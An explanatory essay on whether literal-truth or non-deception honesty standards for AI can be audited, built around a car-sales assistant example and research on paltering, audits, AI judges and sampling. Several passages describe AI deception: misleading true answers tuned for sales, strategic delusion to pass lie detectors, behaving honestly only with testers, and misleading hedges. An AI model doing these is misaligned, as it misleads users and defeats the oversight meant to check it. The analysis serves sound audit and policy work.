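# Literal truth or non-deception: which honesty standard for AI can be audited

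## What it takes to check whether an AI is honest

An honesty requirement for artificial intelligence is a rule about what an AI system may tell people. It can be part of a statute, a contract, an industry code or a developer's own policy. The systems it covers are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early and detailed proposal for such rules, points out that a small group running one system could hold millions of personalised conversations. It adds that such a system could hide deception by telling falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to everyone better informed, so that nobody able to spot a falsehood would hear it.

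A literal-truth standard prohibits an AI only from making false statements, while a non-deception standard prohibits it from creating false beliefs by any means, including true statements, omission or emphasis.

Evans and colleagues call a system "honest" if it states only what it believes and "truthful" if it states only what is true, so a badly misinformed system can be honest in their sense. Everyday usage of "honest" is looser and includes not misleading people, which is why literal truth and non-deception can both seem like honesty requirements.

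### A question about a used car

Suppose a car dealer's website has an AI sales assistant, and a buyer asks whether a certain car has had engine trouble. The assistant can consult the car's service history, which lists two engine repairs. It replies, accurately, "That car passed its inspection in March."

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) used a very similar sale in the negotiation experiments in *Artful Paltering*. The seller's car failed to start twice in the past year. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the seller can reply that it drives smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. They call this paltering, which means saying true things to leave a false impression.

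If the assistant had answered "No, never", its statement would have been false, even if the dealer had forgotten to load the repair history. Whether it would also have been a lie depends, on the traditional definition, on what the assistant believed and intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives that definition as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. An innocent mistake is therefore not a lie, but a true statement can be one, as in Sartre's story *The Wall*, where a prisoner lies to his interrogators by sending them to look for a comrade in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is hiding somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there.

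The inspection reply is true and, on this definition, not a lie. If it leaves the buyer thinking that the engine has been fine, it is a misleading truth, a true statement that leads its listener to a false belief. The assistant could also have misled her by omission, for example if she had said that the engine had presumably never given trouble and the assistant had simply moved on to financing.

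Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb because the buyer has been deceived only if she ends up with a false belief or, on a common amendment, keeps one she would otherwise have dropped. If she sees through the inspection reply, it was at most an attempt to deceive her. A lie, by contrast, is still a lie if nobody believes it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can deceive by accident. Many hold that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" as the wider word for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or not.

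That dispute becomes awkward when the speaker is a machine, because there is no settled way to say what a language model believes or intends. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and does not require the system literally to have beliefs or goals. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence and deception relate in language models, does consider intent. Its instructions require the judge to find evidence of deliberate misleading, so an ordinary factual error does not count and a contradiction is not enough. If the car assistant was tuned to close sales and regularly gives evasive answers like this one, it would be deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition. A judge who needs signs of deliberate misleading, and has only one transcript with one true sentence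 in it, would probably not call it deceptive.

### Who does the checking, and what they hold

A rule against either kind of statement does little unless somebody can tell when a system has broken it. Auditability is the extent to which independent checkers with realistic access and budgets reach the same, correct verdict on whether a system complied. Agreement alone isn't enough, because checkers can all share the same misconception. Access and budget matter too. Three investigators with a month and unrestricted access could probably determine what happened in one car sale, but that approach wouldn't work for a rule that covers a million conversations a day.

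Evans and colleagues describe two people who might do this work. A certifier tests a system before its release, for instance by posing as several hundred car buyers. An adjudicator handles complaints after release, judging either the disputed statement or the whole system. A court can also adjudicate, with legal force, and can order a dealer to hand over documents. Outside evaluators, such as academic groups and auditing firms, run their own tests, sometimes with the developer's help.

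People checking an AI's honesty usually have a transcript, but the facts are harder to get. A certifier who invents the test cases already knows the facts, because she wrote the two repairs into the fictional service history herself. An adjudicator handling a complaint about a real car has to get the history from the dealer, who has an interest in the outcome.

Access to the model itself is rarer still. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant more access typically do so through individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. They place the best current practice at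 the first level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company under audit. The paper covers safety and security in general, but an auditor would need the same access to the model's internals, its training process and staff for interviews to find out why a sales assistant answers as it does.

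### What each verdict requires

The verdicts differ in what a checker has to establish before reaching them.

| Finding | A false statement | A lie (traditional definition) | Deception | Where to look in the car case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words, in context | Needed | Needed | Needed, along with what went unsaid | The transcript |
| The facts | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Service history, inspection certificate |
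| What the listener inferred | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | The buyer's account, or a test on other readers |
| What the listener would otherwise have believed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Similar buyers who got a different reply |
| What the speaker believed and aimed at | Not needed | Needed | Needed on some definitions | Instructions to the assistant, training records, perhaps the model's internals |

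A literal-truth audit of the inspection reply is short. The checker identifies the assistant's claim that this car passed an inspection in March, confirms it against the certificate, and clears the assistant. The checker doesn't consider the repairs, because the assistant asserted nothing about them.

An audit for deception has to begin with the buyer's question. She asked about engine trouble, and people generally assume that an answer bears on the question, so she may well take the reply to mean that there was nothing worth mentioning. This is an implicature, which is what a listener reasonably takes a speaker to mean beyond the literal words. The checker compares it with the service history and finds it false. The checker must then ask whether the reply affected what she believed. If she already assumed that the engine was sound, silence would have left her with the same belief, while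 a plain account of the two repairs would have corrected it. The verdict can therefore depend on which alternative the checker compares the reply with, and the transcript does not settle that.

Intent, where the definition requires it, is even harder to check. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a chatbot that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same output could have three causes. The model may have lacked the information and made up something plausible. It may have had the negative evidence but agreed with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have been pursuing an objective that the false belief served, such as keeping the user engaged. For the car assistant, one could add a fourth possibility, that its search of the records happened to return the inspection certificate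 first.

Researchers sometimes choose a target that falls between the columns of the table. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage and deception with probes (small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations), targets the "knowing falsehood", a reply that asserts at least one thing the model believes to be false. This definition expressly leaves out deceptive intent and misleading truths. The researchers therefore don't have to examine the listener, but they still need an account of what a model believes, which they concede is difficult to give in general. By one of their criteria, a model counts as believing a statement if it is known to do well on training text that it could predict only by having absorbed the statement as true.

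### The trade-off

A rule against falsehoods alone is easier to check than a rule against deception, but it permits more deception. Evans and colleagues knowingly accept that tradeoff. They would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which for them includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. But they judge this too vague for a precise standard, because developers would not know what it requires and institutions could not apply it fairly. Their narrower standard ignores why a system made a statement and how any particular listener took it, and it almost never requires the system to volunteer information. An auditor using it can skip the last three rows of the table, and the car assistant passes.

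"Narrow" and "broad" are slightly misleading labels, though, because neither standard fully contains the other. If the assistant says "No, never" to a buyer who has already read the service history, it has said something false without deceiving anyone. And if the rule against deception requires intent, a false answer caused by a gap in the database breaks only the literal-truth standard.

Part of the trade-off is true by definition, since a standard that prohibits only false statements cannot count the inspection reply as a violation, however good the checkers are. But the claim that falsity is easier to check could be wrong. A verdict that depends on more findings can go wrong in more ways, but how hard each finding is varies from case to case. Competent people confidently disagree about whether minimum wages raise unemployment (an example from *Truthful AI*), while few readers of the car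 exchange would hesitate to call the reply misleading. In a pilot study by Rogers and colleagues, 100 online participants read definitions and then sorted short descriptions of deceptive acts. On average they correctly identified 2.58 of 3 palters and 2.65 of 3 outright lies, a difference well within chance. The descriptions included facts that a real checker would have to find, so the result suggests that people can apply the concept but doesn't show how well a real audit would work.

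Audits of AI systems can give different results depending on which model does the judging. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how the design of such audits affects their results, had one language model play the user in 120 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another model then judged each transcript for deception, defined to include implying more than the evidence warrants. When the same judge reviewed the transcripts five times, it found between 81% and 83% of them compliant. When different models judged the same transcripts, the figure ranged from 80% with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 95% with xAI's Grok 4.3. Even judges with similar totals often flagged different conversations. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave totals two points apart but disagreed about 26 of the 120 transcripts. One judge's consistency therefore does not show that an honesty standard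 can be audited reliably.

A wider standard may also look worse in such an audit because it gives the judge more criteria to get wrong. "Do not state falsehoods" can be one criterion, but a rule against misleading by any means will tend to need several. Fogliato and colleagues fail a transcript if it breaks any one applicable criterion. If a judge wrongly marks a breach with probability α on each of k criteria, and the errors are independent, the judge will wrongly fail a clean transcript with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>. With α at 2%, that is 2% for a single criterion and about 18% for ten. They offer the formula as a simple model and warn that real errors need not be independent.

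None of this measures the gap between the two standards. To measure it, one would want the same judges to rule on falsity alone and on deception, in conversations where the right answer is known. Fogliato and colleagues also report comparable sensitivity for other safety concepts, so some of the unsteadiness may come from using AI judges at all and have little to do with deception.

How much deception a literal-truth standard would leave lawful is also an open empirical question. The answer depends on how much deception now relies on true statements, and on whether that share would grow if false statements were penalised and misleading true ones were not. Researchers have barely begun to measure this. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They found that all 50 test for made-up content, 18% test for omission, and three touch on statements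 that are technically true but misleading, though none focuses on such statements. They suspect that a strategically deceptive system may prefer misleading true statements because this form of deception is the hardest to detect and penalise.

Evans and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that banning severe falsehoods would avert a significant fraction of the harm, partly because a suspicious user can ask a follow-up question. The car buyer could ask whether the service history lists any engine repairs, and an assistant required to be literally truthful would have to say yes or visibly avoid answering. But we can't determine from the definitions how many buyers would think to ask after hearing that the car passed its inspection.

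## Why the Truthful AI proposal targets negligent falsehoods

Broad truthfulness, an ideal that Evans and colleagues consider too vague for a standard, also includes being clear, informative and mostly cooperative in conversation. These requirements are hard to enforce. If the rule is "be informative", the dealer has to guess whether the assistant must mention only the engine repairs, or also a replaced windscreen and the model's reputation for weak gearboxes. A buyer who suspects a breach can't show exactly what the assistant had to disclose, and two certifiers may disagree about it. A dealer who fails the test then has good reason to call it unfair.

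### What the narrow target leaves out

Under the proposal's narrower ban on falsehoods, "No, never" is judged the same way whether the developer tuned the assistant to close sales or the assistant made a mistake, and whether the buyer is a novice or a mechanic. Typical listeners still matter a little, because Evans and colleagues would interpret an ambiguous sentence as people would probably understand it.

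The system may also stay silent nearly all the time. Evans and colleagues explain this risk by comparing a truthful AI to a deductive system in logic, which is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A truthful AI resembles a sound system, and it would resemble a complete one if it also stated any truth that somebody asked for. They want developers to pursue both qualities together, since a system that never says anything is perfectly truthful, but their standard enforces only truthfulness. A car assistant that answered every question about engines with "I can't comment on that" would comply, and only customers' irritation would discourage it.

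### Falsehoods as a stand-in for lies

Evans and colleagues care about falsehoods mainly because they want to prevent lies. They define an AI "lie" without reference to belief or intention, as a false statement that results from strong selection for the speaker's benefit and little or no selection for truth. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they had in mind in 2021, made false statements in most long conversations, but these typically did little harm because most people knew not to trust it and its errors were rarely both believable and important. The greater danger would come from a system that considers many possible sentences and chooses the one most likely to produce a sale.

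Under a more precise version of their definition, whether a statement is such a lie depends on what the system would have said in similar situations where the facts, or the speaker's interests, were different. If the car assistant answers "No, never" for cars with no repairs, two repairs and six repairs, its answer follows the dealer's interests and ignores the service history. A certifier could test such variations before release, but an adjudicator with one complaint and one transcript often could not. Evans and colleagues would instead prohibit every falsehood that an AI system could have recognised. This rule covers both lies and careless errors, and it requires developers to put at least some effort into truth.

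The substitution has a drawback, because selection for sales can just as easily favour a true but misleading sentence, such as the inspection reply. Evans and colleagues expect AI to get better at misleading people without violating any fixed norm, which is one reason they want the norms to become more demanding over time.

### From falsehoods to negligent falsehoods

A flat ban on falsehoods would not work, because enforcers do not always know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore start from "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood varies with the context and may change as AI improves. A statement that is more likely true than false can still count as a suspected falsehood if it is worded too confidently. If the evidence gives an engine a 60% chance of lasting another five years, "It will certainly last five years" could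 count as a suspected falsehood, while "It will probably last five years" would not.

The AI system doesn't always know what is false either. It would be unfair to penalise a statement that all the available information supported, or an error that no current AI could have recognised. So Evans and colleagues narrow the ban again, to negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Feasibility depends on the information the system had, how well contemporary AI understands the subject, and the field's standards of evidence. The benchmark is what comparable AI systems would have said, because companies could escape a rule based on the particular system's capability by deploying weak systems.

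Evans and colleagues divide responsibility for a violation between the developer, who builds the system, and the principal, who deploys it and may set its objectives. In the car example, the principal is the dealer. Their rules would probably apply to a false "No, never" as follows.

| Why the assistant gave the false answer | Negligent? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The service history listed the repairs, but the assistant was poor at using it | Yes, if comparable systems would have done better | The developer |
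| The dealer instructed the assistant to deny engine trouble | Yes | The dealer |
| The dealer never gave the assistant the service history | Plausibly treated as if the assistant had "knowingly" stated a falsehood | The dealer |
| A previous owner hid the repairs, and everyone had good reason to trust the records | No | Nobody |

These amendments bring back some of the vagueness that led Evans and colleagues to reject the broad ideal. "Unacceptably likely", "feasibly" and "standards of evidence" are all open to interpretation, and two adjudicators might disagree about whether the dealer should have supplied a particular document. The narrow standard is still easier to apply in one respect, because adjudicators don't have to determine what this buyer inferred. They have to assess only the state of the world, the available information and the performance of other systems.

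### Severity and sanctions

Evans and colleagues would focus on severe negligent falsehoods, which anyone well informed about the situation would judge to be obviously far from the truth. They suspect that sanctions should rise sharply with severity.

*Truthful AI* argues that AI systems could reliably avoid severe falsehoods because they don't have to answer every question. A system can decline or say that it is unsure, and expressing doubt makes any resulting error much less serious. The paper gives arguments but no measurements for this claim and for its prediction that banning severe falsehoods would prevent much of the harm.

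Severity also affects how an evaluator should score a whole system. If the evaluator averages the accuracy of the system's claims, many half-truths can outweigh one complete falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and calculating how negligently false it is as (1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>, where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst claims. With *a* = 1, two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. With *a* = 3, each of those half-truths counts for 0.125, so eight of them equal one complete falsehood. The formula doesn't fix *a*, and the choice depends on how much worse one thinks a complete falsehood is than a series of exaggerations.

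### Why not test for harm?

Laws against falsehood often require proof that someone was harmed, and a rule for AI could do the same. Evans and colleagues reject this requirement because a checker would have to trace a statement's consequences as well as examine the statement itself. The car buyer would have to show that she relied on the assistant's answer, that she would otherwise have bought a different car or paid less, and that the engine cost her money.

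A harm test would also miss people who suffer only indirectly and people who never realise that anyone deceived them. If the assistant's answers led a thousand buyers to overpay slightly, few of them would complain. Evans and colleagues expect that checking whether a statement is true will usually take much less work than assessing its harm, especially once software does most of the checking. They guess that assessing harm will take longer to become easy.

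The argument about cost is persuasive, but a harm test has the advantage of applying whether or not the words were true. A buyer who lost money because of the inspection reply could have a claim under a harm test, but she has none under a ban on negligent falsehoods.

### Why not test for belief?

Another option is to enforce honesty in Evans and colleagues' sense, so that an AI system may state only what it believes. They call a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, and a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A rule that enforces only honesty therefore depends on the system's beliefs being accurate to ensure truthfulness.

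Evans and colleagues' most practical objection to a standard against lying is that nobody can read the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system. A developer who wanted a system that could lie freely could build one that is very hard to interpret, perhaps one to which the concept of belief barely applies. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if getting around the honesty checks earned more reward. Certifiers could approve only systems whose beliefs they can read, but that might restrict developers to a few designs or require heavy oversight, and fewer developers might then take part.

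It may also be unclear whose beliefs count. Evans and colleagues draw an analogy with a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know is false. People might reasonably say that the company lied, even though the spokesperson did not. The car dealer might use one model to read service records, another to draft answers and a third to rewrite them in a friendly tone. If one of these steps omits the repairs, perhaps no single model says anything it believes is false. A truthfulness standard could still hold the company that built most of the system responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

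Truthful AI's last objection concerns what it calls strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards the car assistant for sales and penalises it for saying things it doesn't believe. When a falsehood would help sell the car, the assistant can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe it. A developer could also induce the false belief deliberately, or switch it on only for certain conversations. The assistant would then pass a perfect lie detector while misinforming customers. It would still fail a test for negligent falsehood, because that test compares its statements with the evidence and with what other systems would say.

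Strategic delusion was hypothetical when Evans and colleagues described it, and they present it as a flaw in enforcing *only* honesty. They still see a place for certifying honesty within a wider scheme. They call truthfulness the best target only "in the first instance". Later standards might also consider a system's honesty, whether a falsehood was motivated or random, and whether it caused harm.

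### Whether machines need their own rule

Most people could not meet this standard. Evans and colleagues note that it would mean never saying anything experts think is probably false, never telling white lies, and never telling a joke or story without a caveat. They give two reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people.

One reason for targeting negligent falsehoods is that the pressures that restrain human liars work less well on AI. Many laws require an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a language model. Social disapproval doesn't deter a chatbot, and the people who deployed it can plausibly claim that its lie was an accident. A firm that wants to deceive people on a large scale normally needs employees to do it, any of whom might talk to a journalist, but with AI it doesn't need accomplices.

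The other reason is that a high standard may have fewer drawbacks when applied to machines than to people. Developers could eventually build systems that cannot lie, and adjudicators could examine recorded conversations, whereas the same approach for people would require constant surveillance. Restricting what an AI system may say also threatens free speech less than restricting what people may say.

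*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that defamation by AI requires no new legal categories or legislation. It cites a complaint against Meta by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that the company's Llama model falsely claimed he took part in the January 6 Capitol riot. According to the paper, the law treats a defendant's mistake the same way whether it comes from a mental slip or from the careless design or operation of a machine under her control.

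This weakens the argument from intention, but only where the law already penalises carelessness. Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, so it does not help the car buyer, who was given false information. Evans and colleagues also accept that a person could face a negligence charge for failing to prevent harmful lying by an AI, but they worry that laws written for people who choose their own words will have less force against people who did not choose the words directly.

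### Support from a source as a substitute for truth

Researchers have also asked the narrower question of whether a source supports a statement, leaving aside whether the statement is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for this developed at Google. The system must supply a source, P, along with its statement, s. The statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

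A checker must first work out what the statement means in context. In one example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The checker expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the expanded statement passes.

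Checking a statement against its source can require arithmetic and background knowledge. A source might give running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. To confirm that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, the checker has to add the figures, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues still found moderate to high agreement among trained annotators who applied this test to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

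The test is easier than judging truth because the checker doesn't have to establish the facts independently. Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures. The test would therefore pass a statement based on a forged inspection certificate and fail a true statement that has no source. It would also pass the original inspection reply, because the genuine certificate fully supports it. Expanding a statement fills in who "he" is and which album the user meant, but not what a car buyer would infer from an evasive answer.

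Chatbots connected to search engines later made cited sources familiar to ordinary users, but a cited source may not support the claim attached to it. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) describe asking Microsoft's Bing in December 2023 why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson was indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. Anyone who opened the link and applied Rashkin and colleagues' test would have caught the error.

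### A broader duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want the law to cover far more than false statements. They worry most about subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers that sound authoritative, because these can convince even experts. Evans and colleagues would instead begin with claims that any informed person can recognise as false.

Wachter and colleagues target "careless speech", which they define as answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as truthful and that have at least one of several defects. Some defects involve falsehood, such as invented facts or inaccurate summaries of a source. Others can occur in an answer that contains no false statement. The answer may rely on a single school of thought, omit signs of uncertainty, or lack context that the user needs to interpret it. The inspection reply would probably have the last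 of these defects. A checker also wouldn't have to ask what this buyer believed, because the definition refers to an average user.

The two proposals agree about harm and intention. Wachter and colleagues do not attribute care or intention to a model, and they trace careless speech to decisions by the companies that provide the model. They also consider its harms too gradual and diffuse for individuals to sue over. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* finds only limited duties of truthfulness in European Union law, mostly confined to particular sectors such as journalism and advertising. Under the liability rules then under negotiation, a claimant would have had to prove that the provider was at fault, that the fault caused the output, and that the output caused the damage. The European Commission has since withdrawn one set of those rules, the AI Liability Directive,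 and the withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*.

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. They say the duty must be broad, since a narrow one would miss harms that build up slowly. Providers would have to align their models with established facts, draw on diverse sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public and local stakeholders on especially contentious subjects. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true. Evans and colleagues also fear that political interests could capture whoever judges truth. They would let an AI system propose unorthodox views as long as it expressed suitable uncertainty.

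Part of this duty would be fairly easy to audit, because a checker could confirm that a provider had published its reports and consulted the public. Judging whether a particular answer was careless is harder, and Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about it. The dealer's assistant could keep giving the inspection reply even while its provider's reports were all in order.

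## Checking whether a statement is false

The car assistant's "No, never" is very easy to check because it makes one claim, which a service history can settle. Most of what chatbots write is longer. Suppose the dealer's assistant writes each buyer a two-page report on a car's history, its likely running costs and how it compares with rival models. To audit the report for falsehoods, a checker has to break it into claims, work out what each claim means, find out whether it is accurate, and ask whether an AI system could have known better. To judge the assistant as a whole, the checker then has to combine many such verdicts. Evans and colleagues sketch a method for each step, and researchers have since automated several of them.

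### Splitting a text into claims

One sentence can contain several claims. "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco" contains two, and Evans and colleagues would check them separately. They would still read each claim in the context of the earlier ones, partly because a checker can find contradictions only by comparing claims.

Methods for checking long AI reports differ in how finely they divide the text. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, uses software to extract "atomic" claims, each small enough to verify on its own. Reports don't repeat a citation every time they rely on it, so the software also has to trace some claims to a source cited several sentences or even sections earlier. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps whole sentences because software makes mistakes when splitting them, and it marks the whole sentence down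 if any part fails. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) similarly tells its checker to count a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content as wrong, and to check only core claims that public sources can settle.

The measured rate of falsehoods depends on whether the checker counts sentences or atomic claims. Suppose a car report has 50 sentences with four facts in each, and one of the 200 facts is false. The report is then wrong in 0.5% of its atomic claims but 2% of its sentences. A legal limit on the rate of falsehoods would need to specify the unit.

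Splitting a report into separate claims can also hide how likely it is that one of them is false. Suppose enforcers accept any claim that is at least 80% likely to be true, and the report states that the car has had one owner, that its mileage is genuine, that the gearbox is original and that nobody has ever towed with it. If each claim is 85% likely to be true and the four are independent, all of them pass, but the chance that all four are true is only about 52%. A buyer who pays extra because of the whole description is relying on all four being true, and nobody checked how likely that was.

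### Deciding what a claim says

Evans and colleagues use the sentence "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" to show how ambiguity complicates an audit. Everest is the tallest mountain but not the largest by volume. They would give each interpretation an accuracy score between 0 and 1, weight it by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way, and add up the results. If "tallest" gets a weight of 0.8 and "largest by volume" gets 0.2, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

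Whether 0.8 is good enough depends on the threshold that enforcers choose, and the score depends on the audience. For geologists comparing the volumes of volcanoes, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, and the same sentence would score 0.3.

Evans and colleagues would score vague statements on the same scale, by how close they came to the truth. If an assistant predicts that something will happen "around 2pm" and it happens at 2:20, the prediction might earn 0.8. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean that evaluators are 80% sure a precise claim is true, that a vague claim was nearly right, or that an ambiguous claim has a false reading that carries a fifth of the weight. More evidence would help in the first case, but in the last the assistant only needed clearer wording.

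The weights make an audit of literal truth depend on listeners, which it was meant to avoid. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each interpretation by the probability listeners would give to the AI system saying, if asked to clarify, that this was what it had meant. An auditor can estimate that probability only by surveying listeners or making assumptions about them, and an audit for deception needs the same kind of evidence.

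The two audits nearly overlap on the inspection reply. "That car passed its inspection in March" has one obvious literal meaning, which gets all the weight, so the reply scores 1. If an auditor decided that the reply also meant "and there is nothing to report about the engine", and gave that reading a weight of 0.6, the score would fall to 0.4. The falsity audit would then catch a true but misleading statement without any change to the formula. The clarification test excludes this reading only if buyers expect that the assistant, when challenged, would say it had been talking only about the inspection.

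Checking for falsity and checking for deception therefore differ in degree. Both depend on how listeners understand the words, but a falsity auditor can often tell what listeners will understand by reading the sentence.

Evans and colleagues recommend that one group decide what a statement claims before anyone else judges its accuracy. All the evaluators would then judge the same claims, and outsiders could see which step led to a disputed verdict. Developers could also automate one step before they knew how to automate the other.

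### Finding out whether the claim is accurate

Evaluators can easily check an inspection date. A forecast of the weather in a particular place on a particular day next year is harder to check, but they can estimate the probability from the usual weather there and compare it with the forecast. For the effect of minimum wages on employment, they may not even have a defensible probability. On such questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise confident answers on either side and allow any suitably unconfident answer. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees, because people can correct a mistaken consensus only if somebody is free to challenge it.

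A claim that states a probability can still be confident. An AI system that announces, after considering all the evidence, that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is very confident about the number and gives its listener no reason to look further. Evaluators could call that negligent whether they thought 72% was too high or too low.

If hedging protects developers from penalties, they may have their systems hedge everything. Evans and colleagues compare such hedges to terms of service that nobody reads, though they expect irritated users to push developers to hedge less. They also worry that a hedge won't protect some people against a highly skilled deceiver, and suggest that a system might have to state the consensus view whenever it contradicts that view.

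Hedges also convey information, so they can leave a listener with a false belief. If an assistant that can see a car's whole history says "I couldn't tell you whether the gearbox is sound", a sensible buyer will start to worry about the gearbox. If the claims an assistant labels "very uncertain" turn out to be true 80% of the time, regular users will learn to read the label as 80%, whatever the words mean. Evans and colleagues hold that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to be judged a negligent falsehood. That makes hedging safe for the developer, even when the hedge misleads the listener.

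Checking is harder when the evaluators know less than the system they are judging. If they penalise every claim they can't verify, users lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, but if they let such claims through, the system can lie without penalty. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought that a group of human experts with enough resources could still outperform AI on almost any question. For example, scientists could check a system's prediction of a protein's shape by running a laboratory experiment.

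Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has since compared people and AI systems on FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* put the human baseline at around 30% for the average team, or 52% with more generous scoring, and predicted that AI systems would probably soon do better. Such a team could not reliably mark a stronger system's answers without an answer key.

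Mathematicians can partly avoid this problem because a solution can be much easier to check than to find. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems limited to those whose solutions a computer can verify. Epoch AI also links to AI-generated proofs for some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

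Few claims about used cars or minimum wages can be checked that way. Evans and colleagues suggest that enforcers could instead verify that developers used training methods known to produce truthfulness, or use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. They consider it very unclear whether a system that learned to answer checkable questions truthfully would also be truthful about everything else.

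### Deciding whether the falsehood was negligent

Facts that came to light only after the assistant spoke can show that its statement was false, but not that it was negligent. One test for negligence compares the assistant with similar AI systems. Evans and colleagues imagine a hat-selling system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. The claim is negligent if almost every other hat-selling system would have been significantly more truthful, even if only by saying "I don't know". But this test fails if one company's system dominates the market, or if every system learned to exaggerate because that increases sales. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but that would cost money in each new field, and they would have to decide how much weight their system should give to selling hats.

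In the other test, evaluators score the statement for accuracy, and so do benchmark AI systems that developers have trained to predict the evaluators' scores using limited resources. The statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold, such as 0.5. If the evaluators give "The engine has never had trouble" 0.05 and the benchmark systems give it 0.1, it is a negligent falsehood. If the evaluators give "Nobody has towed with this car" 0.1 after tracking down a former owner, but the benchmark systems give it 0.7 based on the records, the assistant made an excusable mistake.

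This second test is easier to apply across fields because a benchmark system doesn't have to know how to sell anything. But people may struggle to score single statements consistently, and would probably find it easier to say which of two statements is more accurate. Evans and colleagues also add an exception for probabilities. If the evaluators put the chance of gearbox failure at 20%, the benchmark systems put it at 60% and the assistant said 40%, the assistant's estimate isn't negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark's is.

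Under either test, the standard rises as AI improves, without any change to the wording of the rule.

### Judging a whole system

To approve the car assistant, a certifier has to estimate how often it states negligent falsehoods. The choice of denominator can create bad incentives. If the score is falsehoods per claim, a developer can improve it by having the assistant add obviously true remarks, such as that the car has four wheels.

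If a fraction p of the assistant's statements are negligent falsehoods, a certifier who checks n statements at random has a (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> chance of finding none. With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, that chance is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. So a certifier who checks 3,000 random statements and finds no negligent falsehoods can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

If a sample contains no false statements, the 95% upper limit on the rate of false statements is about 3 divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million statements. One false statement in a sample of 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%, because a system with that rate would produce no false statements in about 37% of such samples.

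Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. An assistant that makes a million statements a day could tell a thousand negligent falsehoods and still fall within the limit. The average also doesn't show who hears them. If an assistant that advises car buyers misinforms only the 1% who know least about cars, and one in ten of its statements to them is false, its overall rate is still 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the statements are independent random draws from real use. False statements tend to cluster within conversations, so it is safer to sample whole conversations. Before release there are no real conversations to sample, and hired or automated testers may not behave like buyers. Evans and colleagues warn that a system could be truthful with testers and lie to everyone else. They suggest that evaluators could search the first few hundred conversations after release, with users' consent.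 If 300 conversations contained no negligent falsehoods, evaluators could put the share of all conversations containing one at no more than about 1%.

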